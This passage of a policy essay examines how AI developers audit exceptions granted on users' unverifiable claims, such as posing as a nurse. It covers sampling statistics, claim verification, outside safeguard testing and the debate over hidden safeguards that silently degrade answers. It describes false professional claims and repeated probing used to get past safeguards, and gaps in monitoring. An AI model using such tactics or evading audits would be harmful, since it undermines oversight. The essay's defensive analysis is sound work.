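A log of claims would contain people's jobs, illnesses, ages and clients, and could attract fraudsters like those who tricked Revolut. The simplest protection is to store less. Most entries need only the kind of claim, how the answer changed and a random code in place of the user's name. The developer could keep full conversations only for a random sample and for cases flagged by its monitoring. With 100,000 exceptions a month, a 3% sample would leave 3,000 full conversations to protect, plus the flagged ones.

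After a block, Anthropic's system can already record which model took over the conversation, so that later messages go straight to that model. It keeps this record for about an hour and stores a hash, a short code computed from the conversation, instead of the messages.

A hash could help with appeals, even though a reviewer can't read the conversation from it. If a user kept a copy of the conversation, the developer could compute the hash again to check whether the user had altered the text. Anthropic doesn't propose this use, which would require keeping the hash for weeks instead of an hour. Short, predictable messages would also need extra protection, because someone who stole the hashes could test guesses such as "I am a nurse" until one matched.

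Deleting conversations early also has a drawback, because a victim or an investigator may not come forward until months later. For everyday use, a reasonable compromise is to keep the bare entry longer than the conversation. Anthropic's requirement that vetted security users let it retain their data is easier to justify, because one of those users could do far more damage.

### How many exceptions do auditors have to read?

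Misuse of exceptions is probably rare, so auditors need large samples to measure it. If a share *p* of exceptions is misuse, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If auditors read 300 exceptions and find no misuse, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 1%, which still allows nearly 1,000 misuses among 100,000 exceptions. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, they have to read 3,000 without finding any. At five minutes each, that would take one person about six weeks.

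Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 exceptions are misuse. A random sample of 1,000 will contain one on average, and there is a 37% chance that it will contain none. Random sampling is a poor way to find rare misuse, so reviewers also need to look where misuse is more likely, such as among accounts that have claimed several unrelated professions. Suppose this monitoring flags 2,000 exceptions, including 60 of the 100 misuses.

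| What reviewers read | Number read | Misuses among them, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1,000 | 1 |
| Random sample | 3,000 | 3 |
| Random sample | 50,000 | 50 |
| Everything monitoring flagged | 2,000 | 60 |

Auditors can't estimate the overall misuse rate from the flagged exceptions, because those were flagged for looking suspicious. They also need a random sample of the other 98,000. If they read 1,000 of those and find no misuse, they can report 60 known misuses and be 95% confident that there are fewer than about 300 more. In this example there are actually 40 more, but a sample of 1,000 is too small to establish that.

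These calculations assume that reviewers make no mistakes. If they wrongly mark 1% of honest conversations as misuse, a random sample of 1,000 will produce about ten false alarms for each real case. A second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's verdict should catch many of the false alarms.

Mistaken refusals are probably much more common, so auditors can measure them with smaller samples. If reviewers apply the developer's own rules to 400 randomly chosen refusals and judge that 80 were mistaken, the estimated rate is 20%, give or take about four percentage points. An audit that sampled only exceptions would miss these mistakes, and the developer could improve its results by refusing more people.

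### Misuse that leaves no trace

Even a perfect reviewer sees only the conversation. OpenAI says that many uses its policies prohibit, such as spam and scams, are hard to address through the model's behaviour because they depend on what people do with the text afterwards. A poisoner posing as the nurse might end the conversation with a polite thank-you, as a real nurse might, so a reviewer might not be able to tell them apart.

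Auditors can conclude much less from a clean sample when misuse often leaves no sign in the conversation. Suppose only one misuse in 20 leaves a sign. If auditors read 3,000 exceptions and find nothing, the rate of visible misuse is probably below 0.1%, but the full rate could be as high as 2%. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it presumably varies by subject. Auditors can examine the commands an agent used to break into a company, but they can't tell from a list of medicines what the user did with it.

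Information from outside the developer could fill part of the gap. Anthropic promised in June 2026 to notify the US government of significant patterns of misuse and to send it threat reports before publishing them. Auditors would also benefit from reports sent to the developer. If police found that a suspect had used a chatbot, they could tell the developer, which could then complete the last field of the log entry. This would still miss unsolved crimes and cases where nobody checks the suspect's chatbot account.

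### Which claims deserve any weight?

Researchers used hit rates to expose weak reasons for police stops. A developer could do something similar by inviting a random sample of users who claimed a profession to prove it after they have received their answers. Suppose it invites 200 self-described nurses, of whom 120 prove it, 10 send false documents and 70 don't reply. Between 60% and 95% of the 200 were telling the truth, depending on how many of those who didn't reply are nurses.

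That is a wide range, but it may be enough to compare claims. If only 30 of 200 self-described toxicologists proved their profession and 150 sent false documents, the developer should give that claim much less weight. The check can't show whether a real nurse meant well, and it doesn't work for claims about purpose, which users can't document. It also involves collecting more personal data from honest people, so participation should be voluntary and the developer should delete the documents once it has recorded the result.

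Paired tests can separately measure how a claim changes the reply. Testers would send the same request with no claim, with a relevant claim such as "I'm a nurse", and with an irrelevant one such as "I'm a baker". The irrelevant claim is a control that the study of legal claims by Kucherenko and colleagues lacked. Testers would then keep the claim the same and vary details about the claimant, such as the nurse's name or dialect. If nurses with some names got fuller answers than others, this would reveal a bias that reviewers couldn't see in any single conversation.

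Testers need about 700 requests in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 10% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, if they compare only the totals. Comparing the replies pair by pair can reduce that number. The requests should be different from one another, because the result of repeating 12 requests 60 times would still depend on the choice of those 12. Some should be plainly harmful, since a model that treated every user's claim as true would otherwise score very well.

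### Who should do the checking?

In New York, the reviewers closest to the officers were the most lenient, which is a good reason not to let the team that writes an exception be its only judge. AI developers already let outsiders test their safeguards, mostly by trying to get past them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists tests of cybersecurity safeguards by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by outside researchers in a bounty programme. Anthropic says the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June changes and agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

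Tests like these are valuable, but they check only whether harmful requests get through, so a safeguard that blocked every request would pass. An audit of exceptions would also have to cover honest users whom the model refused. The auditor would have to draw the sample, because a developer who chose which conversations to hand over could leave out the model's mistakes.

Anthropic's proposals of June 2026 would extend outside testing. It offered designated government partners early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, and promised to share new safeguards for independent testing. It also wants a common security and evaluation standard, voluntary at first, and says that rules based on this work should become law and apply equally to all frontier developers. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it is drafting a scale for judging how serious a way around a safeguard is. The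 draft has four criteria:

- how much capability the user gains beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of harmful task it opens up
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone else could obtain the technique

The scale is meant for technical bypasses, but it would suit false claims too. Anyone can think of inventing a profession, and it takes no skill, so a false claim that worked would rate as severe on both effort and availability. Its overall severity would then depend mainly on how much help it unlocked and for how many tasks. Developers can do little to make a simple lie harder to think of, which is another reason to keep each exception small.

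Honest users also need a way to appeal. Anthropic tells businesses to contact support with the request ID if they have reworded a request and the safeguards against copying the model's internal reasoning still block it. Appeals about exceptions should be decided by someone who didn't write the rule. The decision will usually come too late to help the nurse's patient, so it will mainly help later users. If the refusal was a mistake, the developer should correct the rule or retrain the model rather than just apologise.

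A wrongly blocked user may also have been charged for the request. Anthropic charges for blocked requests in some categories, including biology, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It says it does this only where it measures few false positives. Cybersecurity blocks are free if they come before the model produces any output. The charge is a sensible deterrent to people who send thousands of requests, but a biologist who wins an appeal should get a refund.

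Finally, developers should publish totals, as phone companies do for emergency data requests. They should report how many claims of each kind the model received, how many led it to give a fuller answer, how many cases the auditors read and what they found. The definitions should stay the same from year to year, or the figures will be as hard to compare as the FBI's. Too much detail would help liars choose what to claim, so the public could get figures for broad kinds of claim while auditors see figures for each profession.

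### Should users know when the model doesn't believe them?

Anthropic found out in June 2026 how strongly users object to restrictions they can't see. In its June 9 launch announcement for Fable 5, it listed the subjects on which a weaker model would take over and promised to tell users whenever this happened. The system card added a restriction on requests about developing advanced language models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original wording. These safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and would "limit effectiveness", for example by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model.

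The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic changed the plan the day after the release, keeping the restriction but saying it would visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give businesses using the API a reason for each refusal (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

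*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes Anthropic's explanation for hiding its safeguards. Anthropic said that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, and that this takes time to get right. Hidden ones can have a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that hiding them had been "the wrong tradeoff". The safeguards applied to a subject and didn't depend on who users said they were, but a developer faces a similar choice between visible and hidden safeguards when its model discounts a claim.

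*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the strongest case for secrecy before arguing against it. An attacker who tries many versions of a request learns something each time they are told that a safeguard has blocked one. They learn much less if the safeguard silently makes the answer slightly worse, because that looks like an ordinary mistake. Commenters disagreed about how long this would fool a capable opponent. One thought that a state would recognise the pattern within hours, leaving only ordinary users deceived. Another doubted this, because outsiders had never seen the model's full-strength answers and had nothing to compare with.

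The post's main objection is that users can't report mistakes they never see. Complaints had helped Anthropic make its earlier safeguards more precise, and a hidden safeguard would cut off that information. It could also grow in scope without anyone outside the company noticing. Safety researchers the author had spoken to couldn't tell whether the restriction covered their own work, and were very reluctant to use the model. A hidden safeguard can therefore deter honest people even when it never affects their requests.

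One commenter said that the switch to visibility also brought many more false positives, and described being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The answers were so good that the commenter wouldn't have known about the move without the notice. The commenter found the notice only a minor irritation, and could complain because of it.

The objection to secrecy is even stronger in the nurse's case, because she might act on a list without knowing it was incomplete. The model should therefore always tell users when it has withheld something, and roughly what, even though participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues preferred vague answers to refusals.

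The model should not, however, tell her that it doesn't believe her. It usually has no evidence that she is lying, and the accusation would be insulting and probably wrong. OpenAI's April 2025 guidance similarly asks for brief, neutral refusals. If the rule is to ignore claims on that kind of question, the model can say so without helping a liar, who would learn only that lying doesn't work there. It might tell her that it has left out the amounts, that it can't take her job into account because it has no way to check it, and that the hospital pharmacist can help.

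It makes sense for the model to be more cautious about explaining its decision when a claim could have unlocked the restricted behaviour but didn't fit the rest of the conversation. If the model said which detail seemed wrong, a liar could correct it and try again. The model could instead tell the user that the answer is limited and how to appeal, and record the detail in the log so that a reviewer can judge whether the model was right.

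Such a notice also has to reach the person asking. In Anthropic's own apps, users see which model answered after a safeguard has intervened. But when a business builds a product through the API, Anthropic returns the reason to the business's software, which doesn't have to display it. A nurse using a hospital's chatbot might see only an error message or a weaker answer. Anthropic could require businesses to pass the notice on.
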